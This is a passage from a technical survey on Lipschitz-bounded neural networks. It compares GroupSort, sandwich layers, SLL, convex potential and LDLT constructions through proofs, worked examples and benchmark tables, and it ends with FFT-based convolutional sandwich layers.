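The theorem rules out computing |x| exactly, but a deep capped network can come close. The network represents the input as the vector (x, 0) in the plane. At each layer, an orthogonal matrix rotates the plane so that ReLU removes a small component from the vectors that come from negative x, while a large bias keeps ReLU from changing the other coordinate. Each removal turns these vectors by 180°/n and multiplies their length by cos(180°/n). After n layers, they point the same way as the vectors from positive x, which keep their full length. On any bounded range of inputs, the network computes x for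 positive x and cos(180°/n)ⁿ · |x| for negative x. The factor cos(180°/n)ⁿ is 0.61 with ten layers and 0.95 with a hundred.

The cap also affects networks trained on real data. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10, and the steepest slope they observed on the training data was closer to 8. As they lowered the bound, more neurons stayed active on most inputs. In the worst case, about 10% of the neurons were active on every input, so they acted as purely linear units.

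The cap on the weights, not ReLU, causes the difficulty. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that certain 1-Lipschitz ReLU residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set.

### Sorting in place of ReLU

Anil and colleagues keep the cap but replace the activation with their GroupSort, which divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. MaxMin, the version with groups of two, returns the larger and the smaller of each pair, while FullSort sorts the whole layer. Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, and the gradient keeps its length when it passes back through the activation. The theorem above does not apply to GroupSort because GroupSort does not act on each neuron separately.

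A network with MaxMin activations can represent the absolute value exactly using two weight matrices of spectral norm 1. The first matrix maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 return |x|.

Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The theorem applies to networks with a limit on the largest absolute row sum of every weight matrix after the first, and they left open whether it also holds when the limit is on spectral norms. Their construction computes the maximum of two functions by stacking the two networks side by side, which can produce a matrix with spectral norm above 1 even if neither part's norm exceeds 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) studies which piecewise linear functions such constrained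 networks can represent.

To measure the practical difference, Anil and colleagues trained capped networks to reproduce a cone, a function with slope 1 in every direction away from its tip. They scored each network by the difference between its average outputs on two sets of samples, which they chose so that the best 1-Lipschitz function scores 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
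|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They used the same kind of score to tell real MNIST images from artificial ones. Higher is better, but the best possible value is unknown. With ReLU, replacing spectral normalization with orthonormal weights raised the score from 0.95 to 1.40. Also switching the activation to MaxMin raised it to 2.16. MaxMin with spectral normalization scored 1.36, so each change on its own helped by a similar amount.

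Sandwich layers and GroupSort can both recover functions like |x|. Sandwich layers keep ordinary activations and let the weights grow where neighbouring layers compensate, while GroupSort keeps the weights capped and uses sorting as the activation. Wang and Manchester's guarantee does not extend to sorting, because their proofs assume that the activation acts on each neuron separately, with a slope between 0 and 1.

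### Weighted spectral norms

Wang and Manchester's Proposition C.1 shows that the bound on a sandwich network is also a product of norms, but with each weight matrix multiplied by suitable factors first. With ⁺ for the pseudoinverse, the three kinds of weight matrix satisfy

```
first:    ‖ B₀⁺ Ψ₀ W₀ ‖  ≤  √(2γ)
middle:   ½ ‖ Bₖ⁺ Ψₖ Wₖ Ψₖ₋₁⁻¹ (Aₖ₋₁ᵀ)⁺ ‖  ≤  1
last:     ‖ W_L Ψ⁻¹ (Aᵀ)⁺ ‖  ≤  √(2γ)
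```

where A and Ψ in the last line belong to the final hidden layer. To verify the middle line, substitute the weight formula Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁. The scalings cancel and leave Bₖ⁺Bₖ · Aₖ₋₁ᵀ(Aₖ₋₁ᵀ)⁺, which is a product of two orthogonal projections and so never lengthens a vector. The Jacobian of the whole network is ½ times the product of these weighted matrices, with the Jacobian 2AᵀJB of one sandwich layer between each pair of neighbours. Those Jacobians also have norm at most 1, so the total is at most ½ · √(2γ) · √(2γ) = γ.

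The ordinary norms ‖Wₖ‖ have no such limit. A network that applies |x| eight times in a row, with two neurons per layer, has first and last weight matrices of norm √2 and seven matrices of norm 2 in between. The product of these norms is 2⁸ = 256, yet the network has Lipschitz constant 1, and the sandwich form certifies it.

Composing absolute values is more useful when the layers have biases. For example, the graph of ||x| − 1| is W-shaped, with slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its corners. The network's weight matrices have norms √2, 2 and √2, and rescaling them to meet the cap of 1 on each norm would flatten the slopes to ±¼.

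Sandwich layers can also represent every capped network that uses a slope-restricted activation, including every ReLU network with spectrally normalized, orthogonal or almost-orthogonal weights. This follows from the completeness theorem, because all these networks satisfy the LipSDP condition with γ = 1 and Λ = I. The first pivot, R₀ = 2I − W₀W₀ᵀ, is at least I because ‖W₀‖ ≤ 1. Its inverse is then at most I, so the next pivot, 2I − W₁R₀⁻¹W₁ᵀ, is also at least I, and the same argument applies to each remaining hidden layer. The final pivot, I − W_LR⁻¹W_Lᵀ with R the pivot before it, is therefore positive semidefinite.

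### Comparison with exact constants

For very small networks, one can compare both bounds with the true Lipschitz constant. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes the constant exactly by splitting the input space into regions where the network is linear and discarding those that cannot contain the steepest slope. The table covers networks that Splittgerber trained without a Lipschitz constraint. The wine and abalone networks predict a wine's quality and an abalone's age, and have two hidden layers of 12 and 16 neurons respectively. The first row averages results from 20 networks trained on |x|.

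| Task and activation | Spectral-norm product | LMI bound | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Wine, ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Wine, MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 |
| Abalone, MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 |

On the ReLU wine network, the product of the separate layer bounds is 3.4 times the true Lipschitz constant, while the LMI bound is 6% too high. On the abalone network, the LMI bound is almost twice the true constant. The LMI figures for MaxMin rely on an extension of LipSDP to sorting activations.

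The comparison also shows the effect of the multiplier error. For most ReLU networks, Splittgerber used the version of LipSDP with coupled multipliers. It returned 1.30 on the wine network, below the true constant of 1.74, and 5,895 on a network for bike rentals, where the true constant was 10,802. The table uses only diagonal multipliers.

Splittgerber also trained ordinary ReLU networks on |x|. Their exact Lipschitz constants averaged 1.15, but the products of their layers' spectral norms averaged 3.12. ReLU networks therefore easily learn a function close to |x| when their weights are unconstrained.

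### Fitting a square wave

Wang and Manchester compared four constructions on a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between 0 and 1. On the interval from −2 to 2, it jumps at −1, 0 and 1. No Lipschitz function can follow a jump exactly, so the best fit has the steepest slope its bound allows there. A good construction should come close to that slope.

Wang and Manchester compared networks built from AOL layers, orthogonal layers, sandwich layers and SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which are residual layers derived from a matrix inequality for a single layer. Each network had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. To match the parameter counts, the sandwich layers had 86 neurons each and the others had 128. They trained the networks for 200 epochs on 300 random points, with mean squared error as the loss and Lipschitz bounds of 1, 5 and 10. They then searched for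 the steepest slope between two inputs by taking gradient steps on both. Tightness is the steepest slope they found divided by the bound.

| Certified bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, a fit can rise from 0 to 1 over a distance no shorter than 0.1. At the slopes in the table, that distance is at least 0.106 for the sandwich model, 0.155 for the orthogonal model and 0.209 for the AOL model.

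The gap arises when layers are combined, because Wang and Manchester found that every individual AOL, orthogonal and sandwich layer came within 1% of its own bound when that bound was 1. The AOL and orthogonal networks lose slope because the directions that one layer preserves best are not the ones that the next layer preserves best. The sandwich network compensates with larger weights. The product of their spectral norms was 65.9, although the network's certified bound was 1 and the steepest slope found was 0.999.

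The result at bound 1 fits the theorem of Anil and colleagues well. The jumps are one unit apart, so a fit that crosses the middle of each jump with slope 1 or −1 reaches the top or bottom of the wave just as it must turn back. This fit is a zigzag with one of those two slopes almost everywhere, and no capped ReLU network can represent it exactly.

Tightness measures how much of the permitted slope a trained network uses, so it depends on both the quality of the bound and the success of training. A network that computes a constant function would score 0% under any certificate. The experiment also didn't include an orthogonal model with GroupSort, which would have been a stronger competitor on this kind of function.

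### The case for the spectral-norm product

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is worth reconsidering. They say it is loose mainly because ordinary networks are poorly suited to it, and that a different activation and training method can correct this.

Several of their theorems identify where the looseness comes from. For a single linear map followed by an activation, the product is exact for almost all square weight matrices. It becomes loose once a second linear map follows, because the biases then decide whether the neurons reinforce or cancel one another. One of their examples adds d ReLU neurons with alternating signs,

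f(x) = Σ (−1)ⁱ ReLU(x + bᵢ), with d even.

If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and f is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half of the neurons are active for x between −1 and 1, and their slopes all have the same sign, so f has a slope of size d/2 there. The spectral-norm product is d in both cases. The LMI with Λ = I gives a bound of d/2, which is exact for the alternating biases but too large for the equal ones, where the true Lipschitz constant is 0. No matrix inequality that ignores the biases can give a smaller bound, because the same bound has to hold for the alternating biases.

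Uneven scaling between neurons is another source of the gap, and it can make the product of a ReLU network's layer bounds arbitrarily large without changing the function. In Kuang and colleagues' rescaling test on an MNIST network, balancing the neurons closed more than half of the gap between the product and ECLipsE's bound. They add that the remaining gap almost vanishes in other cases, such as when the network was trained with an adaptive optimizer.

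A third theorem concerns networks of square matrices with no activation whose product is the identity. The product of their spectral norms reaches its minimum, the true Lipschitz constant of 1, when every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. Kuang and colleagues conclude that penalizing the product of norms during training should make the bound tighter, since a large network can usually compute nearly the same function in many ways.

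### Sine and cosine activations

Their replacement for ReLU sends each number v to the pair (cos v, sin v). The derivative of this pair is (−sin v, cos v), whose length is always 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change. It also makes biases unnecessary in the hidden layers, because

sin(v + b) = sin b · cos v + cos b · sin v.

A shift by b becomes a choice of weights on sine and cosine, which the product bound can take into account. For example, sin v + sin(v + π) is always zero, but its product bound is 2 when it is written with biases. The bound drops to 0 when the sum is written with sines and cosines, because the coefficients cancel. A trainable scale λ for each neuron changes the pair to (λ cos(v/λ), λ sin(v/λ)) without affecting the bound, much as Ψ does for tanh. This activation can't go into a sandwich layer, because the slopes of sine and cosine range from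 −1 to 1.

Kuang and colleagues train the network on its ordinary loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks while it is below. The bound can exceed the target during training, and one of the final MNIST networks ended with a bound of 77.60 against a target of 77.43. A sandwich network is always certified to meet the chosen bound.

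They compared the methods on MNIST at ten target bounds from 10 to 100, with hidden layers 100 neurons wide. As a control, they trained a ReLU network with the same penalty on the product. The table gives the training loss at four of the ten bounds.

| Target bound | Sandwich, ReLU | Penalized product, ReLU | Penalized product, sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
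| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The sine and cosine network had a lower loss than the sandwich network at eight of the ten bounds. The ReLU control had a lower loss at only three, all above 50, and at a bound of 10 the control's loss was 7.5 times the sandwich network's. So the new activation accounts for most of the advantage. With ReLU, the sandwich layer did better wherever the bound was strict. The two ReLU methods also differ in how they train, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the matrix inequality alone.

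These differences had almost no effect on classification. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound. Most of the losses in the table are very small, which means the networks already fit the training images almost perfectly.

### Autoencoders

Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Accurate reconstruction requires a map that preserves the distances between images, so a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 must operate close to that bound. The baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the images onto the best flat subspace of the given dimension. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, multiplied by 1,000.

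| Method | Width 8 | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 27.29 | 17.24 | 9.29 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich, ReLU | 42.01 | 30.49 | 19.10 | 12.02 | 7.77 |
| Penalized product, ReLU | 37.87 | 28.29 | 19.09 | 10.61 | 6.02 |
| Penalized product, sine and cosine | 33.37 | 22.66 | 13.28 | 7.03 | 3.38 |

The sine and cosine network had the lowest error at every width, 12–24% below that of PCA. Here the ReLU control also beat the sandwich network at every width, though only slightly at width 32. MaxMin networks with orthonormal weights roughly matched PCA.

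The sandwich network's poor result must come from training, because the network can represent PCA. A projection has spectral norm 1 and can be split into capped weight matrices, and large biases keep every ReLU active over the limited range of pixel values. Gradient descent did not find these weights or any that worked as well.

The search for steep slopes gave similar results in this experiment, finding slopes of only 0.11 to 0.39 in the sandwich networks and 0.52 to 0.76 in the sine and cosine networks. The sandwich networks were therefore far from the 99.9% tightness they reached on the square wave. The true Lipschitz constants may be higher, because such a search is less reliable with 784 inputs than with one, and Kuang and colleagues ran it from only three starting points per network.

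The autoencoder results come from a single random seed. The bound of 1 also applies to a distance between images that each neural network learned along with its weights, rather than to Euclidean distance. Nothing limited how far the learned distance could depart from the Euclidean one, so a bound of 1 could correspond to a much larger Euclidean bound.

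## Comparison with SDP-based residual layers

A sandwich layer sends its whole input through an activation. The SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) in the square-wave experiment are residual layers, which also add the input to the result, so part of the signal bypasses the activation along a skip connection. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) derived SLL in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* from a matrix inequality that the sandwich layer satisfies in a different way.

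### One inequality for a single layer

The inequality applies to any layer of the form

h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b),

where Wᵀ contains the neurons' input weights, G their output weights, and H is the part of the layer that bypasses the activation. For two inputs that differ by Δx, the signals entering the neurons differ by WᵀΔx. Write Δz for the difference between the neurons' outputs. As in the LipSDP condition, one requires

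‖Δx‖² − ‖HΔx + GΔz‖² ≥ 2ΔzᵀΛ(WᵀΔx − Δz)

for all vectors Δx and Δz. Slope restriction makes the right-hand side nonnegative for every actual pair of inputs, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. In matrix form, the requirement is

```
[  I − HᵀH         −HᵀG − WΛ  ]
[ −GᵀH − ΛWᵀ        2Λ − GᵀG  ]   ⪰  0
```

This is Theorem 4 of Araujo and colleagues. As in the corrected LipSDP condition, Λ must be diagonal.

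When H = 0, the inequality becomes the one-hidden-layer certificate from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The sandwich layer is the solution Wᵀ = √2 Ψ⁻¹B, G = √2 AᵀΨ and Λ = Ψ², as in the first proof of the layer's Lipschitz bound.

With H = I, the top left block is zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must also have zeros beside that block, so G = −WΛ. What remains is 2Λ − ΛWᵀWΛ ⪰ 0. Writing T = 2Λ⁻¹ turns this into

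T ⪰ WᵀW,  h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

The skip connection in an SDP-based residual layer already reaches the Lipschitz bound on its own, so each neuron can only push the signal back along its weight vector. With one ReLU neuron, weight vector w and T = ‖w‖², the layer leaves one side of a hyperplane unchanged and reflects the other side onto it, like folding a sheet of paper. In one dimension this gives x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. A sandwich layer needs two neurons to represent the same function.

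### Convex potential layers

The first layer of this kind came from differential equations. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, treated a residual network as a flow in continuous time, with each layer as one step. If the flow runs downhill on a convex function φ, two points moving along it never get further apart, because

(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ(∇φ(x₁) − ∇φ(x₂)) ≥ 0.

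The vector Wσ(Wᵀx + b) is the gradient of such a function whenever σ never decreases. A finite step can overshoot, but the distance between two points still cannot grow if the step size is at most 2/‖W‖². The convex potential layer takes the largest step allowed:

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wσ(Wᵀx + b).

This is the residual layer above with T = ‖W‖²I.

### The choice of T

Any positive diagonal T with T ⪰ WᵀW also makes the linear map x ↦ WT^(−1/2)x 1-Lipschitz. Araujo and colleagues use this to pair familiar linear layers with residual ones.

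| T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²I | Spectral normalization | Convex potential layer |
| I, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | Residual orthogonal layer |
| Row sums of \|WᵀW\| | Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | SLL with all qᵢ equal |
| Weighted row sums of \|WᵀW\| | Variant of AOL | SLL |

Here |WᵀW| is the entrywise absolute value of WᵀW. The residual layers need an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, which rules out GroupSort, but the linear layers work with any 1-Lipschitz activation.

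SLL trains one positive number qᵢ per neuron and sets

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ.

The Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates a matrix's eigenvalues from its row sums, guarantees T ⪰ WᵀW for every choice of the qᵢ. The formula requires one matrix product and some sums, but no matrix inverse or iteration to find ‖W‖.

Giving each neuron its own entry in T can help considerably. Suppose W has two perpendicular columns of lengths 2 and ½. The convex potential layer uses T = 4I, so the second neuron can lower the slope along its own direction only from 1 to 0.875. SLL uses T = diag(4, ¼), so each neuron can lower the slope along its own direction to −1.

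The formula still excludes many valid choices of T, partly because taking absolute values removes cancellation between neurons. For the three unit columns 120° apart from the previous section, T = 1.5I is enough, but the three entries from the SLL formula average at least 2 for any choice of qᵢ, because qⱼ/qᵢ + qᵢ/qⱼ is never less than 2. The convex potential layer does better here, so SLL does not strictly generalise it, although Araujo and colleagues describe SLL as a generalisation.

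The formula also fixes T at ‖w‖² for a single neuron, because the q's cancel, so the layer can only make a full reflection. A smaller change, such as x − ½ReLU(x), needs a T four times as large, which the inequality allows but the formula cannot produce. A semidefinite program could in principle find the best T at every training step, but Araujo and colleagues consider this impractical beyond toy examples.

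The published code for SLL originally violated the Lipschitz guarantee. To avoid division by zero, it divided by qᵢ + 10⁻⁶ instead of qᵢ, which made T slightly too small when qᵢ was large and much too small when qᵢ was tiny. With one neuron and q = 10⁻⁶, T is half its correct value, and the layer has slope −3 where the neuron is active. Hu and colleagues reported the problem, and Araujo and colleagues published a correction in October 2023. One of their fixes was to write each qᵢ as an exponential, as the sandwich layer does for Ψ.

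### Bounding layers separately or together

SLL requires each layer to satisfy the bound individually. Sandwich layers do too, but by the completeness theorem this doesn't exclude any feedforward network that satisfies the network-wide inequality, because the factor Aₖ can account for whatever distance that inequality uses between two layers. In SLL, H = I, so the skip connection passes the input through unchanged, and the same Euclidean distance must be used for each layer's input and output.

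Two small residual layers show how loose the product of per-layer bounds can be. The first maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + ReLU(x₂), x₂), and the second maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − ReLU(x₂), x₂). The second undoes the first, so together they compute the identity, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Each layer alone shears the plane where x₂ is positive, which gives it a constant of 1.618, so SLL would exclude both. Multiplying the two bounds gives 2.618. A matrix inequality for both layers together certifies 1.618, because it accounts for the opposite signs of the ReLU terms but treats their slopes as independent.

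According to *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Havens and colleagues (2023) studied how convex potential, SLL, almost-orthogonal and sandwich layers interact in equilibrium networks, whose neurons feed back into themselves.

### A residual layer with bound 1.001

For a bound γ other than 1, one can rescale an SLL layer to γᵖh(γ^q x), where p and q are nonnegative and add up to 1. Wang and Manchester show in their Example 4.1 that this misses some layers that the inequality certifies. Their example has two neurons:

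```
h(x)  =  x  +  [ 1    0     ]  σ( [ 0   0 ] x + b )
               [ 0    0.001 ]     [ 0   1 ]
```

The first neuron's output does not depend on the input, so it only adds a constant to x₁. The second neuron raises the slope along x₂ from 1 to at most 1.001, so the layer is 1.001-Lipschitz.

To certify a general γ, replace I − HᵀH in the single-layer inequality with γ²I − HᵀH. (Wang and Manchester print γI there and GᵀG/γ in the last block. Their example does not satisfy that version.) All the matrices in the example are diagonal, so the condition splits into one 2 × 2 matrix per coordinate. With λ₂ = γ² − γ = 0.001001, these are

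```
x₁:  [  0.002001   −1       ]      x₂:  [  0.002001   −0.002001 ]
     [ −1           2λ₁ − 1 ]           [ −0.002001    0.002001 ]
```

The second matrix is positive semidefinite, and so is the first once λ₁ is at least about 250.4.

A rescaled SLL layer cannot have these weights, because its output weights are −2γᵖWT⁻¹. A neuron with zero input weights would therefore also have zero output weights, but the first neuron here has input weights of 0 and an output weight of 1.

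This argument rules out the weights but not the function. With ReLU and zero biases, the layer computes the same thing as

x₁ = 1.001x₁ − 0.001 ReLU(x₁) + 0.001 ReLU(−x₁),
x₂ + 0.001 ReLU(x₂) = 1.001x₂ + 0.001 ReLU(−x₂).

The right-hand sides describe a residual layer with three neurons and T = 2,002I, multiplied by 1.001. Other biases only add a constant shift. So a wider SLL layer can reproduce the example if T may be any diagonal matrix with T ⪰ WᵀW, as in Wang and Manchester's definition of the layer.

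The slanting layer (x₁ + ReLU(x₂), x₂) is a stronger example. The single-layer inequality certifies its exact Lipschitz constant of 1.618, but no single rescaled SLL layer of any width can compute this function. The Jacobian of an SLL layer is I − 2WT⁻¹JWᵀ, where the diagonal matrix J contains the activation slopes. It is always symmetric, whereas the slanting layer's Jacobian is asymmetric when x₂ > 0. For the same reason, one SLL layer cannot rotate the plane by 90°, although two can, because two reflections make a rotation. A single sandwich layer can perform this rotation on any bounded set of inputs if its biases are large enough to keep every neuron active.

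On the square wave, SLL matched the sandwich layer at a Lipschitz bound of 1 but performed worse at bounds of 5 and 10, which is consistent with the limits of rescaling.

### Depth and approximation

Skip connections help deep networks preserve signals and gradients. Where a layer's ReLU neurons are all off, an SLL layer passes signals and gradients through unchanged, while a sandwich layer outputs a constant. If the columns of W are orthonormal and T = I, a residual ReLU layer reverses the directions of its active neurons and leaves all other directions unchanged. Its Jacobian is then orthogonal at almost every input, so the gradient keeps its length at any depth. Anil and colleagues proved that nonlinear ReLU networks with capped weights cannot do this, but their theorem covers only networks without skip connections. Sandwich layers can also preserve gradients, but they have to learn suitable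 arrangements of neurons, such as the pair that computes |x|.

Araujo and colleagues trained SLL networks with 27 to 135 layers, while Wang and Manchester's sandwich networks for colour images have six layers before the final linear step. Very deep SLL networks can therefore be trained, but very deep sandwich networks may be trainable too. A drawback of the skip connection in SLL is that the output must have as many coordinates as the input, whereas a sandwich layer can change the width freely.

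Residual networks also have the approximation theorem from the previous section, proved by Murari and colleagues in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. It covers ReLU networks whose layers have the gradient-step form x − ηWσ(Wᵀx + b), with the step size η small enough to keep each layer 1-Lipschitz. One version lets both width and depth grow, and another fixes the width and inserts linear maps of limited norm between the residual layers. The theorem applies to the family that includes convex potential layers, but not directly to SLL's formula for T, because that formula doesn't allow small steps in a layer with one neuron. The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers with several outputs.

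The completeness theorem for sandwich layers is about weights and does not establish which functions the networks can approximate. Sandwich layers can reproduce a single fold on a bounded set, using two neurons across the fold and one neuron with a large bias for each remaining direction. They can therefore reproduce any sequence of folds. This is not enough to extend the residual theorem to sandwich layers, because the networks in that theorem may also contain layers whose neurons overlap.

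### Residual blocks with several inner layers

In the layers of Araujo and colleagues, each skip connection passes over a single row of neurons. Ordinary residual networks usually place two or more layers inside each block. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* treats blocks of the form

h(x) = Ax + Bσ(Cₙσ(… σ(C₁x + b₁) …) + bₙ),

with one matrix inequality for the whole block. A is the skip connection, and n = 1 gives the form Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b) again. The corner blocks that the skip connection adds to the matrix are −AᵀB and its transpose. To keep each pivot of the LDLᵀ factorization positive, the paper limits one weight matrix at a time. The basic tool is the map

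M = V(αI + VᵀV)^(−1/2), with α > 0,

whose spectral norm is below 1 for every real matrix V. The skip connection is A = γM, and each Cⱼ is √2 M multiplied by a square root of the previous pivot. A Cholesky factorization supplies these square roots with about an eighth of the arithmetic that an eigenvalue decomposition would take.

The formulas set every multiplier to 1, so they miss weights that need unequal multipliers, although the paper describes the construction as almost complete.

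A more serious problem is that the residual construction's printed formula for the last pivot omits the cross terms between the skip connection and the last inner layer, so weights that satisfy the formulas can violate the Lipschitz bound. For example, with two inner layers, scalar weights and γ = 1, the formulas permit A = 0.5, C₁ = 0.866, C₂ = 1 and B = 0.77. With ReLU and zero biases, this block has slope 0.5 + 0.77 · 1 · 0.866 ≈ 1.17 for positive inputs, above the bound of 1. The missing terms vanish when A = 0, so the paper's feedforward version is unaffected.

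### A test on 121 tabular datasets

The same paper compares six constructions on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables of measurements. The datasets have 3 to 262 input features and 2 to 100 classes. Every network had four hidden layers, each 32 to 512 neurons wide depending on the dataset, and was trained for at most 100 epochs with four-fold cross-validation. LDLT-R is the residual construction and LDLT-L is the feedforward one. The table gives each method's average rank over the datasets, where 1 is best.

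| Method | Unaltered inputs | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.31 |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| LDLT-L | 2.43 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.60 | 5.73 | 5.56 |

Sandwich layers ranked first for certified accuracy at all four radii, and their lead over each of the other five methods was statistically significant. At radius 72/255, they beat SLL on 95 datasets and lost on 25, with a median advantage of 3.9 percentage points. On unaltered inputs, LDLT-L ranked slightly higher than sandwich layers, but the difference was not significant, with 59 wins for LDLT-L and 62 for sandwich layers. The paper's text puts sandwich layers first on unaltered inputs too.

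LDLT-R's second place is doubtful. If the code follows the printed formulas, the networks' Lipschitz constants may exceed the bound their certificates assume, and the certified accuracies may be too high. A correction could only widen the sandwich layer's lead.

The comparison fixed the networks' widths but not their parameter counts. The largest sandwich network had 1.52 million trainable parameters, compared with 1.08 million for SLL and 0.69 million for the orthogonal network. However, some of the sandwich layer's parameters are redundant because the layer depends on X only through X − Xᵀ. Four hidden layers are also too few for skip connections to help much, though the paper reports that adding layers did not change the rankings.

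LDLT-L drops in rank even though it and the sandwich layer start from almost the same matrix inequality. For ReLU networks, fixing the multipliers at 1 excludes few functions, since rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't change the network's function. The two methods can therefore represent nearly the same networks, and the large difference in their certified accuracy probably comes from how each parameterization behaves in training.

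## Convolutions and computational cost

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which compute each output pixel from a small window of the input and use the same weights at every position. If the image has 32 × 32 pixels and both the input and the output have 64 channels (numbers per pixel), such a layer written out as a matrix is 65,536 × 65,536. A dense sandwich layer of that size would have to invert an equally large matrix at every training step. Wang and Manchester avoid this large inversion with the Fourier transform, as Trockman and Kolter had done for orthogonal convolutions.

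### One small matrix per frequency

The discrete Fourier transform writes an s × s image as a sum of s² wave patterns, each with a complex coefficient. Shifting the image so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge multiplies each coefficient by a complex number of absolute value 1. A circular convolution is a weighted sum of such shifts, so it also multiplies each coefficient by a number. For example, averaging every value in a row with its left neighbour multiplies the wave of frequency ω by (1 + e^(−iω))/2. This factor is 1 for a constant row and 0 for a row that alternates between 1 and −1.

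With p input channels and q output channels, each frequency has one factor for every pair of input and output channels, and these factors form a q × p complex matrix. Different frequencies do not mix, so the condition AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I on the huge matrices splits into one small condition per frequency, and the Cayley transform can solve each separately. Algorithm 1 of Wang and Manchester does this. The version below omits the weight normalization and uses a star for the conjugate transpose, which replaces the ordinary transpose for complex matrices.

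```
trainable:  X (q × q × 3 × 3),  Y (p × q × 3 × 3),  d (q),  b (q)

factors():
    X̃, Ỹ = FFT of X and Y, after padding them with zeros to s × s
    at every frequency:
        Z  = X̃ − X̃* + Ỹ*Ỹ
        M  = inverse(I + Z)
        A* = M (I − Z)
        B* = −2 Ỹ M

layer(h):
    h̃ = FFT(h)
    v  = inverse FFT of  √2 Ψ⁻¹ B h̃       # one product per frequency
    z̃ = FFT(σ(v + b))                      # activation in pixel space
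    return inverse FFT of  √2 A* Ψ z̃
```

The layer must return to pixel space partway through to apply its activation. ReLU acts on individual pixel values, and changing one pixel alters the coefficient of every wave, so ReLU has no simple form in terms of frequencies. Each layer therefore transforms its signal four times. When one such layer directly follows another, the last transform of the earlier layer cancels the first transform of the later one.

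Ψ has one entry per channel, shared by all pixels, so the algorithm can apply it in the frequency domain, where it also multiplies by A and B. A separate entry for every pixel would still satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but the layer would treat different parts of the image differently.

Only about half of the frequencies require a matrix inverse, because the kernels are real and the matrices at opposite frequencies are therefore complex conjugates. For an s × s image, the usual storage format keeps s × (⌊s/2⌋ + 1) matrices, which is 32 × 17 = 544 when s = 32. At that image size, a layer with 64 output channels inverts 544 complex 64 × 64 matrices at every update.

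Inverting an m × m matrix takes roughly m³ multiplications, and a complex multiplication takes four real ones. The 544 inversions therefore take about 570 million multiplications, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for the full matrix. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution of the same size needs about 38 million per image, so the inversions take about as much arithmetic as convolving 15 images. They happen once per update, regardless of batch size. Doubling the number of channels multiplies the arithmetic for the inversions by eight, and doubling the side of the image multiplies it by about four.

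### Edges and strides

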